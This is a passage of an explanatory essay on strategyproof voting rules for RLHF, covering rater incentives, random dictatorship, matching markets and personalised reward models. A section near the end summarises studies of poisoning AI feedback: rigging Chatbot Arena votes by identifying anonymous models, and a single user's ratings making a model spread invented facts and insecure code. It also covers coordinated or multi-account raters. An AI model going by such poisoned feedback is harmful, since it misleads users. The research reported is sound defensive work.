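The raters' chances of being chosen must not depend on what they report. In the first version of the paper, from August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues also required the developer to announce these chances in advance. They later dropped this requirement because reporting honestly is best for a rater whatever the chances are.

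### When the model can write any response

A chatbot usually writes its own response instead of choosing between two supplied ones. In the sedative example, it can choose any of F, C, R and S. If raters can assign any utilities to these four responses, Hylland's theorem applies to that prompt, and majority votes on pairs no longer settle which response to give.

Majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose that, leaving S aside, the raters rank the behaviours F, C, R; C, R, F; and R, F, C. Majorities then prefer F to C, C to R, and R to F, so the developer needs another rule for choosing one. If that rule selects F whenever there is a cycle, the second rater, who likes F least, can falsely rank R first and C second. R then beats both of the others, and the second rater gets R instead of F.

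The developer could avoid cycles by drawing two behaviours at random and taking a majority vote between them. This rule is another of Gibbard's examples of a strategyproof method. But it violates unanimity, because the draw may leave out everyone's favourite. The table applies several rules to the original sedative rankings, which are F, C, R, S for raters 1 and 2 and C, F, R, S for rater 3.

| Rule | F | C | R | S |
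|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a rater and use their favourite | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Draw a pair and take a majority vote | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| Draw a pair, then draw a rater to choose | 44% | 39% | 17% | 0% |

All three rules are strategyproof, but drawing a pair makes the model redirect the user one time in six, even though every rater would prefer either kind of answer to a redirection. Wojtowicz and colleagues can prove unanimity for votes on queries because the query includes the pair, and if R and S are the only candidates, R is the best the model can do.

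A developer who settles each prompt separately and wants to respect unanimity must therefore use a random dictatorship for every prompt with three or more possible responses. Each rater's chance of being chosen can still differ between prompts. For instance, doctors could have a larger chance on medical questions, as long as the developer sets the chances in advance.

### Whether RLHF is strategyproof

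Wojtowicz and colleagues describe conditions under which ordinary RLHF is strategyproof, while Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two RLHF methods are not. The results are compatible because they concern models that use fitted rewards in different ways.

The result of Wojtowicz and colleagues follows from a version, stated in terms of features, of the same best-fit condition that makes the reward match each response's total wins. Suppose the model chooses between two responses with its fitted probability, and the mix of queries is the same in use as in training. Its impact is then the same as if it answered each query by copying a randomly drawn label. If raters always mark the response they prefer, copying a random label is equivalent to picking a rater at random and giving the response that rater prefers.

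The effect of Rater 3's earlier lie, reporting C, R, S, F instead of C, F, R, S, depends heavily on what happens after the reward is fitted. The table shows how often the model would produce each behaviour. In the case where the model writes freely, the starting model is equally likely to produce all four behaviours, and β, which controls how far training moves the model towards high rewards, is 1.

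| How the model uses the fitted reward | Honest labels | After rater 3's lie |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses within a random pair, with the fitted probability | F 44%, C 39%, R 17%, S 0% | F 33%, C 39%, R 22%, S 6% |
| Writes freely, with β = 1 | F 67%, C 33%, R 0%, S 0% | F 32%, C 50%, R 14%, S 3% |
| Always produces the behaviour with the highest reward | F 100% | C 100% |

When the model chooses within pairs, the lie makes F less likely and R and S more likely, and doesn't change C's probability. Rater 3 likes both R and S less than F, so the lie always hurts Rater 3. The percentages for honest labels are the Borda totals of 8, 7, 3 and 0 points divided by 18. Choosing a behaviour with probability proportional to its Borda score is therefore strategyproof, although always choosing the one with the highest score is not.

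When the model writes freely, the lie raises C's share from 33% to 50% but also makes the model sometimes redirect or refuse. Rater 3 gains if they value F less than half as much as C, counting a refusal as zero. So a low β does not make RLHF strategyproof when there are more than two possible responses. If the model always produces the highest-scoring behaviour, rater 3 gains whatever their exact utilities. This case is closest to the setting of Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose examples use the policy that maximises an objective based on the fitted rewards.

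The lie can also benefit the rater who tells it if the mix of queries changes after training. Suppose the raters compare all six pairs during training, but in use the model only chooses between F and C. It would choose C 33% of the time if trained on honest labels and 61% of the time after the lie.

The remaining condition is that labels contain no noise. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater whose honest choices follow the Bradley–Terry model can always gain by exaggerating. Suppose C is worth 0.5 more to rater 3 than F. An honest rater 3 would mark C as better 62% of the time. Marking C as better every time would raise its share by about 13 percentage points if there are three equally weighted raters.

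Kleine Buening and colleagues define honest labels as random draws from the rater's true Bradley–Terry probabilities. Under this definition, a rater who always marks the response they prefer is lying, though it isn't obvious that this should count as a lie. They chose the definition because letting raters change labels after the draw would blur the line between manipulation and correcting noise. Removing noise improves the data if the noise comes from careless reading, but if it reflects how little the rater cares, removing it gives them more influence than their preferences warrant.

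People's choices contain some noise. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse data on kidney allocation in which respondents changed their answer 6.9% of the time when they saw the same question again. The gain from exaggerating shrinks as raters become more decisive, because decisive raters already mark the response they prefer almost every time.

### What random dictatorship costs

Suppose that on one query, the first response is worth 1 more than the second to raters 1 and 2, but 10 less to rater 3. A random dictatorship gives the first response two thirds of the time. Compared with a coin toss, total welfare changes by

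(⅔ − ½) × (1 + 1 − 10) = −1.33.

Always giving the second response would instead have raised welfare by 4. Majority rule, which is also strategyproof, always gives the first response and lowers it by 4. Both rules ignore how strongly rater 3 feels.

Random dictatorship can also miss improvements that would benefit everyone. For example, two raters might both value accuracy at 1, while one values a formal tone at 10 and the other values a casual tone at 10. Every query pairs an accurate response with an inaccurate one in the opposite tone, and the accurate response is formal in half the queries. The raters vote by tone and split evenly every time, so the model chooses the accurate response only half the time on average. If it always gave the accurate response, each rater would be better off by 0.5 per query on average.

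Wojtowicz and colleagues use a similar conflict to prove that no random dictatorship guarantees any positive share of the best possible welfare. The theorem requires that impacts vary in at least two dimensions and that the measure of welfare count more than one person. Gibbard had already shown that such inefficiency is hard to avoid. With three or more alternatives, the only strategyproof rules based on rankings that can guarantee a lottery no other lottery would beat for everyone are those with a single dictator.

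This is compatible with the result that a dictatorship guarantees 1/k of the best welfare, because the two results use different starting points for welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin toss, so it can be negative. If we instead give each rater's worse response a value of zero in the example with gains of 1, 1 and 10, the first response is worth 2 in total and the second is worth 10. The random dictatorship then achieves ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 10 = 4.67, or 47% of the best total.

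More generally, suppose no utility is negative and each of k raters is equally likely to be chosen. Each rater has a 1/k chance of being chosen and getting their favourite outcome, so expected total welfare is at least 1/k times the sum of each rater's utility from their favourite outcome. No single outcome can have a total welfare greater than that sum, so the rule achieves at least 1/k of the best possible total in expectation.

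The argument that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best total did not cover random methods that use the strength of preferences. Hylland's theorem also fills this gap for methods that respect unanimity. If raters can have any utilities, a strategyproof method of this kind must be a random dictatorship, which gets only about 1/k of the best total in the earlier case where all k raters share a valuable second choice but have different favourites. Picking one of a few responses at random can guarantee more than 1/k, but only because it violates unanimity.

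A developer could protect people like rater 3 by limiting how much anyone can lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare subject to such limits, which amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise lose too much. But this can reward raters for exaggerating their losses. Suppose nobody may lose more than 0.2 compared with a coin toss, and rater 3 is really only 1 worse off with the first response than with the second. The model may then give the first response up to 70% of the time. If rater 3 claims to be 10 worse off, the maximum falls to 52%.

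### The cost with real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the cost of random dictatorship from four collections of real choices:

- **Kidney allocation:** Respondents made about 400 choices each between two patients, who differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited.
- **Food donation:** Nineteen people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue each made 45 choices about who should receive food.
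- **Trolley problems:** Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose which of two groups should survive an accident. The researchers kept people with between 100 and 500 responses.
- **LLM responses:** People in five countries compared chatbot responses for the Community Alignment dataset. The researchers kept the 2,387 who had made at least 20 comparisons and reduced the text to 15 interpretable features.

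They fitted a set of weights to each person's choices and treated the questions in each dataset as the queries the model would face. They then compared the policy that maximises total welfare with a random dictatorship in which everyone has an equal chance of being chosen. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question. For example, a margin of 0.66 means a split of 83% to 17%.

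| Dataset | Features | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| LLM responses | 15 | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 7 | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 0.41 | 41.8% |

A random dictatorship loses more welfare where people disagree more. If everyone cared equally about every question and all questions had the same margin M, it would lose a fraction 1 − M of the maximum welfare, or 34% for kidneys and 59% for trolley problems. The estimated losses are smaller, probably because one-sided questions account for more of the welfare at stake.

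These figures measure the welfare lost under random dictatorship, not under strategyproof methods in general. Majority rule on each question is also strategyproof, and it would lose no welfare if everyone cared equally. The comparison also assumes the choices were honest, so it can't show how much welfare would have been lost to lying under other methods. In the first version of the paper, the researchers said misreporting was not yet a major issue for chatbots, but they expected it to matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions.

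Averages can hide large differences between people. In the chatbot data, some annotators did worse than they would have under a coin toss, whether the researchers used random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF or the policy with the highest total welfare. Across the four datasets, random dictatorship produced the smallest differences in welfare between people when choices were nearly noise-free.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the fitted weights. On choices not used for fitting, the weights predicted 87.8% correctly for kidneys, 79.5% for food donation and 74.5% for chatbot responses. Allowing for curved relationships between features and utility clearly improved the predictions only for kidneys, and ignoring the curves there reduced welfare by only about 1%.

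The weights for trolley problems were much less reliable. In a sample of 200 people, they predicted only 60.1% of the held-back choices. Their average log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from giving every choice 50–50 odds. Some of the disagreement behind the 41.8% loss may therefore come from errors in the fitted weights rather than real differences of opinion.

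## When one rater has little influence or information

Since strategyproof methods for a shared model can greatly reduce welfare, a developer might settle for a method under which lying is possible but rarely worthwhile. Economists have good reasons to accept this in large matching markets. With a shared model, raters also have less incentive to lie as the group grows, but they have less reason to answer carefully too.

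### Colleges in large matching markets

Deferred acceptance is strategyproof for the students who apply but not for the colleges. In the earlier example with two doctors, programme A gained by rejecting doctor 1 because this set off a chain of rejections that brought it doctor 2, whom it preferred.

In a market with thousands of programmes, the chain of rejections that a programme starts by lying usually ends without returning to that programme. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, prove that the expected share of colleges that could gain by lying, if everyone else is honest, falls to zero as the number of colleges grows.

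1. Whatever a college can get by misstating its ranking or its number of places, it can do at least as well by declaring some acceptable students unacceptable.
2. Dropping students helps only if a chain of rejections brings a new applicant back to the college.
3. In a large market, many colleges have free places. A rejected student is far more likely to apply to one of them than to the college that started the chain, unless that college is extremely popular.

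The theorem assumes that students' lists stay short as the market grows, that colleges don't keep getting larger, that the number of students doesn't grow much faster than the number of colleges, and that every college would accept any student. Short lists are realistic, since applicants in the American residency match list about 15 of the 3,000 to 4,000 programmes. Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson had earlier estimated from its data that fewer than 1% of programmes could gain by shortening their lists or understating their capacity. In 2005, Nicole Immorlica and Mohammad Mahdian gave the first theoretical explanation of this finding, for colleges with one place each.

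Very popular colleges can remain an exception at any market size. Suppose colleges 1 and 2 each have a one-third chance of being any student's first choice, however many other colleges there are. College 1 prefers student 2 to all others and ranks student 1 second, while college 2 has the opposite order. With probability 1/36, student 1 lists college 1 and then college 2, and student 2 lists the reverse. College 1 can then get student 2 by rejecting student 1, who goes to college 2 and displaces student 2. Kojima and Pathak use this example to correct a claim by Immorlica and Mahdian that honesty is always an approximate equilibrium in large markets. They prove the claim for large markets where popularity isn't too concentrated in a few colleges.

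### Strategyproofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turn the idea into a general standard. Suppose there are n participants, and the reports of the other n − 1 are independent draws from a distribution m that gives every possible report some chance. Let φⁿ(t, m) be the lottery over outcomes that someone faces if they report preferences t. A rule is *strategyproof in the large* if, for every such m and every ε > 0, anyone with true preferences t has

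utility of φⁿ(t, m) ≥ utility of φⁿ(t′, m) − ε

for every false report t′ once n is large enough. This relaxes strategyproofness in two ways. Honesty only has to be approximately best, and only on average over what the others might report.

The Wharton business school uses a rule of this kind to allocate courses. Students report their preferences, and a computer finds prices in an artificial currency and buys each student the best schedule their budget allows. The student manual explains why strategy is pointless: "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)." The prices and a student's budget determine their menu of affordable schedules. One report hardly changes the prices, but it decides which schedule the student gets from the menu, so a careless report can leave them with a worse schedule however large the market is.

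Exact strategyproofness would have been a poor alternative at Wharton. When people need several items each, the only strategyproof and efficient rules are dictatorships.

The Boston school choice rule fails even the weaker standard, because a family can gain by misreporting if it knows just roughly how popular each school is. Two ways of selling government bonds differ in the same way. If winning bidders pay what they bid, they gain by bidding less than their true value even when they can't affect the market price, but if all winners pay the market-clearing price, a bidder in a large auction gains almost nothing by underbidding. Azevedo and Budish report that studies of such uniform-price auctions found negligible underbidding, in one case with only 13 bidders.

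They classify the standard rules for auctions, school places, courses and labour markets in this way. Every rule for which researchers have documented serious misreporting in practice fails the weaker standard. This is good evidence that large matching markets do not need exact strategyproofness.

### When everyone gets the same outcome

A simple fairness condition explains why so many matching rules pass. A rule is *envy-free* if nobody prefers what another participant receives. Suppose participant i considers copying the report of participant j. The gain from doing so has two parts:

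(gain from getting j's outcome, with the overall mix of reports unchanged) + (gain from changing the mix).

Under an envy-free rule the first part is never positive. The second shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

With a shared model, i and j have the same outcome, so the first part is exactly zero. Every rule that treats raters alike therefore passes, including the Borda rule. Azevedo and Budish regard this as a sign that their standard isn't useful for voting. They suggest a stricter version, which also requires that honesty remain clearly better than at least one other report as the group grows. The matching rules that pass the original standard also pass this one, but voting rules fail it because in the limit no report makes any difference to the voter.

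To see how fast one rater's influence disappears, suppose raters vote between a full answer (F) and an answer with caveats (C). One more rater decides the result only if the others are tied. The table shows how likely a tie is under three beliefs about how the others vote.

| Number of other raters | Each is equally likely to prefer F or C | Each has a 52% chance of preferring F | Any level of support for F is equally likely |
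|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12.5% | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | practically zero | 0.001% |

If getting C instead of F is worth 10 dollars to a rater, and 1,000 others are evenly divided, an honest, well-considered vote is worth about 25 cents more than a vote for the wrong answer. With 100,000 others, it is worth 2.5 cents more. Nobody can gain by lying in a vote between two options. Under the Borda rule a rater can, but the gain also shrinks as the group grows, because one ranking matters only if the leaders are within a few points of each other. A large group therefore removes most of a rater's temptation to lie, but also most of the reason to read the answers. A fee can keep raters working, but unless the developer checks their labels, they earn it whether or not the labels are thoughtful.

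This reasoning applies to raters who care only about their own use of the model. A rater who cares what it tells other people may have much more at stake. For example, a rater who would pay one cent per user for 10 million users to get caveats values the change at 100,000 dollars. Even a 2.5% chance of deciding the outcome is then worth 2,500 dollars, which is enough to motivate either careful labeling or lying.

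A developer can limit each rater's influence by adding randomness to the voting rule. *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* (Birrell and Pass, 2011) shows that a randomised, approximately strategyproof rule can approximate any deterministic voting rule. For example, a model could choose each behaviour with probability proportional to e^(0.01 × its Borda total). One rater's ranking can change a total by at most 3 points, so it can change any behaviour's probability by at most about 6% of its value.

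Suppose 666 raters rank the behaviours F, C, R, S and 333 rank them C, F, R, S, where R is redirecting the user and S is refusing. F leads C by 333 points and has a 96.5% chance of being chosen. If one of the 333 reports C, R, S, F instead, C's chance rises only from 3.46% to 3.52%. With just three raters, the same formula would give F a 26% chance and S 24%, so the raters' rankings would barely affect the choice. With many raters, the formula can follow the group's views closely while giving each rater little to gain from lying.

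### How rare profitable lies can be

Economists have also asked how much manipulation must remain under any reasonable voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that somebody can gain by lying in at least one set of rankings. If such cases became exponentially rarer as the number of voters grew, a developer could ignore them.

Stronger theorems rule this out when every voter's ranking is random, with all rankings equally likely. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan (2008), in *Elections Can Be Manipulated Often*, studied votes over three alternatives under *neutral* rules, which treat all alternatives alike. They showed that a random lie by a random voter succeeds with a probability that isn't negligible, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, removed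 the neutrality requirement.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2010), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a bound for neutral rules with q ≥ 4 alternatives and n voters. The share of cases in which somebody can gain by lying is at least

10⁻⁴ · ε² · n⁻³ · q⁻³⁰,

where ε is the smallest share of cases in which the rule's outcome differs from a dictator's choice.

Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, covered all rules with three or more alternatives. They point out that neutrality is often unrealistic in computing. A search engine in child-safe mode, for example, can't return some pages, however people vote. RLHF isn't neutral either, because training favours responses that the starting model was already likely to give.

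We can learn very little from these bounds about a particular group of raters. With four behaviours, 1,000 raters and ε = 0.1, the formula of Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel guarantees a profitable lie in only about one case in 10³³. The more general bound of Mossel and Rácz is even smaller, and they say that their bounds aren't tight. The theorems show that manipulable cases can't become exponentially rare, but such cases may still be uncommon.

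The actual share can be far higher than the bounds. Under plurality voting, each person names one alternative and the one with the most votes wins. With three alternatives and 1,000 random voters, in about 5% of elections the top two are close enough for one voter to change the winner. In those elections, at least one person who voted for the third alternative can almost always gain by switching to the runner-up. But only about one voter in six can do this, so a particular voter could gain in less than 1% of elections. With 100,000 voters, both percentages fall by a factor of ten.

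Real opinions aren't uniformly random. If most raters agree, close results are much rarer than these figures suggest, but on divisive questions they may be more common. *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives* (Carroll, 2013) compares voting rules by how quickly the incentive to misreport vanishes. Knowing that rate is more useful to a developer than knowing that some incentive exists.

### Lies that are hard to find

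John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a voting rule could be safe in practice if finding a profitable lie took too much computation. But theorems about this difficulty concern the hardest cases, and a typical case may still be easy. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel showed that a voter can sometimes find a profitable lie without a clever search, by randomly shuffling four neighbouring alternatives in their ranking. The probability that this works falls only polynomially as voters and alternatives are added. Mossel and Rácz extended this result to rules that aren't neutral.

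When the probabilities are as small as those in the bounds, random shuffling could still take far too many attempts. But computational difficulty offers no protection when there are few alternatives, because a rater who knew the other reports could try all 24 rankings of F, C, R and S.

Raters usually don't know the other reports, which is a more serious obstacle to manipulation. For example, suppose a bond auction has two bonds for every bidder, and all bidders but one will each buy two at up to 100 dollars apiece. If the last bidder asks for one bond instead of two, supply exceeds demand and the price falls from 100 dollars to zero. The lie is very profitable in a market of any size, but only for someone who knows almost exactly what the others will do.

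Under the Borda rule, a rater needs much less information. Suppose someone in the group of 999 prefers C to F. An honest ranking puts C one point ahead of F, while the ranking C, R, S, F puts C three points ahead. If F and C are the front-runners and R is far behind, the lie can only help. The rater doesn't have to know the margin, and could probably guess the front-runners by asking the current version of the chatbot a few questions. The expected gain is tiny, but lying also takes very little effort. Whether raters lie may depend more on habit and conscience than on incentives.

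### Few raters and organised groups

A chatbot with millions of users may learn from a small number of raters. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have recruited raters through crowdwork services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and that a smaller group often has to represent everyone the system affects. A rater's influence is limited by the number of other raters, not the number of users. With 41 raters, each has a one-in-eight chance of deciding an evenly balanced question. If only three of them label medical prompts, each one's chance on those prompts rises to one in two.

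Collecting more labels from the same people doesn't reduce any one rater's influence. If 41 raters each label 1,000 comparisons instead of 100, each still supplies one forty-first of the data. More labels may even make a lie more effective, because they allow a rater to present a consistent set of false preferences. Training then extends those preferences to prompts that no rater saw, so a rater who marks down every response with warnings could affect answers about alcohol as well as sedatives. The median algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues reduces the gain from lying as labels accumulate, but only because it changes how the developer combines the raters' input.

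The calculations for large groups also assume that raters act separately. One liar among the 999 raters can't overcome F's lead of 333 points. But each false report of C, R, S, F narrows that lead by two points, so 167 liars can make C win. That is about half of the raters who prefer C, or 17% of all raters. They could coordinate in an online forum, or one person could do it with 167 accounts.

Strategyproofness would only partly solve this problem. Under random dictatorship, a group with the same favourite can't use misreporting to raise the chance that its favourite is chosen above its share of the raters. But somebody with ten accounts has ten times the usual chance of being drawn. Strategyproofness also doesn't reduce the influence of someone who really wants the model to cause harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from research on adversarial corruption. That research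 assumes that an attacker controls some fraction of the data, and it tries to limit the damage whatever the attacker wants. A developer who hires raters from the internet probably needs both kinds of protection.

### Evidence from AI systems

In 2025, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues simulated such an attack on an offline copy of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors to choose between answers from two unnamed models. Roughly a thousand votes were enough to change a chosen model's position in the ranking. Hiding the models' names gave little protection, because the attacker could tell more than 95% of the time which model had written an answer. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defences.

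Also in 2025, Rui Min and colleagues used about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of new votes could raise a model's rank. Votes on pairs that didn't include the model could help it too. Rater 3's lie in the sedative example worked the same way, changing the contest between F and C through comparisons that left C out.

A third study from that year, by Hilel and colleagues, changed a model's behaviour instead of its rank. The attacker was a single user who could only mark responses as good or bad. After the researchers trained the model on this feedback, it became more likely to state invented facts, write insecure code and repeat false financial news, even in conversations with other users. The researchers carried out the training themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work against a company that filters its feedback.

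All three studies measured what a determined attacker could do, not how often real raters distort their labels. Economists have much better evidence about real participants in the markets they study. Kojima and Pathak quote a senior New York City official who said in 2004, after the city had changed its school admissions, that principals had concealed places under the old system. A school with room for 100 children might have declared only 40 places and filled the other 60 itself. Azevedo and Budish also describe a study of course allocation at Harvard Business School by Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon, who had data on students' submitted and true preferences. They found that students misreported strategically, which reduced welfare.

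Ordinary RLHF data contain only the submitted labels, so they can't reveal such a gap. A developer could look for one by telling some raters, chosen at random, that their labels will shape a model and telling the others that the labels are only for research. If the two groups labelled contested prompts differently, some raters would probably be adjusting their answers to influence the model, although some might be taking more care.

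## Giving each user or group a model of their own

A company can copy a trained model, but not a kidney or a school place. The earlier example had only one copy of each of the three assistants, so one rater always had to settle for R. With unlimited copies, raters 1 and 2 can both have F while rater 3 has C.

If each rater has their own model, giving each one their favourite behaviour is trivially strategyproof, because every rater can get any behaviour whatever the others report. The rule needs no priorities, trading cycles or lotteries, which are used to decide who goes without their favourite. It also maximises utilitarian welfare if each rater cares only about their own model.

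### How personalisation works

The developer still has to find out what each user wants, and most users will compare only a handful of responses, which is too few to train a separate model for each user. As Halpern and colleagues explain, researchers therefore describe each user with a few numbers and use the same system for everyone otherwise.

One way to personalize a reward model is to give each user an *embedding*, a short list of numbers computed from their comparisons, which the model uses when it scores a response. Another is to use *low-rank adapters*, small adjustments to a large model's parameters. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025), each adjustment to the reward model is the product of two thin matrices, one shared by all users and one belonging to a single user. If the original matrix has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin ones are eight numbers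 wide, each user adds about 33,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

A third approach builds every user's reward from the same components. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give user i the reward

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢₘRₘ(x, y)

for response y to prompt x. The components R₁, …, Rₘ are common to all users, and the weights, which are never negative and add up to 1, belong to user i. The developer first fits the components and the weights together, using comparisons from an initial group. When a new user arrives, the developer leaves the components alone and fits only that person's weights to that person's comparisons. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a similar design and need only a few dozen ranked pairs from a new user.

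Bose and colleagues report that their method predicts new users' choices better than earlier methods do. They also point out that it is easier to test these predictions than to test whether people like the responses a personalised model writes, because the people in existing datasets aren't available to judge new text.

A new user's labels don't change anyone else's model, but the user may still gain by labelling dishonestly. Suppose there are two components, one rewarding short responses and the other rewarding detailed ones. A user wants short poems and detailed medical answers, and cares far more about the medical answers. They label eight pairs of poems and four pairs of medical answers. If they label honestly, they choose the short response in eight of the 12 pairs, so the best fit puts a weight of about 0.85 on brevity and the model favours short answers to everything. If they choose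 the detailed response all 12 times, they get long poems but also the medical answers they want.

This lie works because the two components can't represent what the user wants, so an honest report doesn't get the user their favourite item on the menu. But the lie hurts nobody else, and a user who can tell the model directly what they want doesn't need to lie.

### What users still share

The components themselves are a public outcome, because the initial group's labels shape them for everyone. With only one component, all users have the same reward, so the method is ordinary RLHF and rater 3 could gain from the same lie as before. With two components, one can fit raters 1 and 2 and the other can fit rater 3. But if more raters with different views join, they compete for the two components and may gain by exaggerating how much they differ from the others. A later user with unusual preferences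 can only choose a mixture of the components learned from the initial group.

Users are also affected by what other people's models do. Suppose three shopkeepers each have their own model and can choose whether it writes fake reviews. Each gains 1 from posting fake reviews of their own shop and loses 0.8 for each competitor who does the same. Whatever the others choose, each is better off with a model that writes fake reviews, so all three ask for one. Each ends up with 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, but each would have had 0 if none of the models wrote fake reviews.

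Nobody in this example gains by lying about their favourite setting, so the rule is still strategyproof. But it gives everyone a worse result than a common ban would. All three shopkeepers would vote for a ban, and a majority vote between two options is also strategyproof.

The strategyproofness guarantee can fail when models act as agents. Suppose two users' agents negotiate a price with each other, and each user can tell their agent to hold out or to compromise. Holding out is better if the other agent will compromise, but compromising is better than losing the deal if the other agent will hold out. Neither user has a favourite setting to report until they know what the other has chosen, like a pupil who wants to go to whichever school a friend attends. An agent may also email or phone people who have no model of their own and never chose any settings.

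### Common limits and individual settings

A developer can deal with some of these effects by setting common limits and letting users choose their own settings within them. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how the companies' models should behave, both work roughly this way. Users can't remove certain limits, such as those on help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, but they can change defaults such as the model's tone. A business that builds a product on one of these models can also restrict what its own users may change.

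Different strategyproof rules apply to different parts of this arrangement.

| Decision | Whom it binds | Strategyproof rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to ban one kind of answer | Everyone | Majority vote |
| How strict to make a limit on a single scale | Everyone | Median, if preferences are single-peaked |
| Which of three or more policies to adopt, if people may rank them in any order | Everyone | Random dictatorship, if the rule must also respect unanimity |
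| Settings within the limits | One user | The user's own choice, if their favourite doesn't depend on what others choose |

People's preferences about a common limit may not be single-peaked, because users can care about their own needs and also worry about others. Someone who needs full answers about sedatives might like compulsory caveats even less than redirecting everyone to a professional, because caveats would make the answers less useful to them without preventing misuse.

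The developer also has to keep the two kinds of report separate. If it tightens the common limits whenever most users choose cautious settings, someone who wants other people's models to be cautious has a reason to choose a stricter setting than they want for their own model.

The companies currently write the limits themselves. To the extent that they ignore users' views, this is strategyproof, but only because nothing users report can change the limits, as with a rule of always refusing. Conitzer and colleagues point out that when Anthropic researchers first trained a model on a written list of principles, the researchers said they had chosen the principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes.

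Someone must also decide which questions belong in which layer. The choice between F and C seems private if the person asking is the one taking the sedative, but a model often can't tell whether that is the case, and a full answer could endanger someone else. If raters disagree about whether that risk justifies a common limit, they must again make a collective decision.

### A few models for many users

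A developer that doesn't want to maintain and test a separate version for every user could offer a few versions and let each person use the one they like best. Conitzer and colleagues suggest dividing people in advance, for example by country, or collecting feedback first and then forming groups. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that form groups from feedback by clustering raters with similar preferences and fitting a reward model to each cluster.

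If the groups depend on what people report, users can try to influence where the models end up. Researchers study a simplified version of this problem called *facility location*. People report positions on a line, a rule chooses several points, and each person uses the nearest point and is worse off the farther they are from it. The points are usually described as clinics, but *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) notes that the positions can also be political views.

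Suppose a company will build two models for three users, who each report how cautious they want a model to be on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 0, 4 and 7. To minimize the total distance between users and their nearest models, the company should let the users at 4 and 7 share a model. If it puts a shared model at the lower of the two positions, the models are at 0 and 4, and the user at 7 is 3 away from the nearest one.

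If the third user reports 9 instead, the two closest reports are 0 and 4. Those users now share a model at 0, and the other model is at 9, only 2 away from what the third user wants. The lie raises the total distance from 3 to 6. With one model, choosing the median prevents such lies and minimises the total distance, but with two models no rule can always do both.

In *Approximate mechanism design without money* (2013), the journal version of a 2009 paper, Procaccia and Tennenholtz asked how close a strategyproof rule can come to the smallest possible total distance. For two points, they proposed using the lowest and highest reports. Nobody gains by lying, because the people at the two ends have a point exactly where they want it, and anyone in between can only push a point further from themselves.

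This rule can make the total distance between users and their nearest models far larger than necessary. Suppose one user wants 0, another wants 10, and 998 want 1. The rule puts the models at 0 and 10, so 998 people are each 1 away from the nearest model, and the total distance is 998. Models at 1 and 10 would reduce the total to 1. Even a single model at the median would give a total of 10, so adding a second model under this rule makes the total almost a hundred times larger.

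With n people, the total under this rule can be up to n − 2 times the smallest possible. Fotakis and Tzamos (2012), in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a better ratio. They also showed that with five or more people, any such rule whose ratio has an upper limit for each n must either have a dictator or always use the two extremes.

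Fotakis and Tzamos proved that with three or more points, no deterministic, strategyproof rule that treats people alike can keep the ratio below any limit, even if there is only one more person than there are points. To keep the ratio low, a rule has to place points according to which people are close enough to share one, and people can affect that by misreporting their positions, as the user at 7 did. The rule for two points avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the positions of people in the middle, but a third point can't be placed well without using them.

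### What chance can do for several models

Rules that use chance do much better. In 2010, Pinyan Lu and colleagues proposed picking one person at random and then a second with probability proportional to their distance from the first. The rule places the two points where these two people want them. In the example with 1,000 users, the first draw almost always picks someone who wants 1, and the second picks the user who wants 10 about nine times out of ten. The average total distance is about 1.8 instead of 998. In any example, this average is at most four times the smallest possible total.

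In August 2026, three preprints extended these results. Ma and Peng (2026), in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*, reduce the ratio for two points to 11/3. Their rule applies the 2010 rule two thirds of the time and otherwise draws a pair of people with probability proportional to the distance between them. Responses differ in more than caution, so it matters that the rule works on several scales at once if people measure their loss by straight-line distance. They also prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below about 1.21.

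Jia (2026), in *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location*, finds a rule for choosing three points from users' reports. For each group of three reports, it multiplies the two gaps between neighbours, then picks a group with probability proportional to this product. Groups that are well spread out are therefore more likely to be picked. If four users want 0, 1, 4 and 7, for example, the group {0, 4, 7} has a weight of 4 × 3 = 12 out of a total of 30 for the four possible groups, so it is picked 40% of the time. The total distance from users to their nearest chosen points averages 1.6, compared with a minimum of 1.

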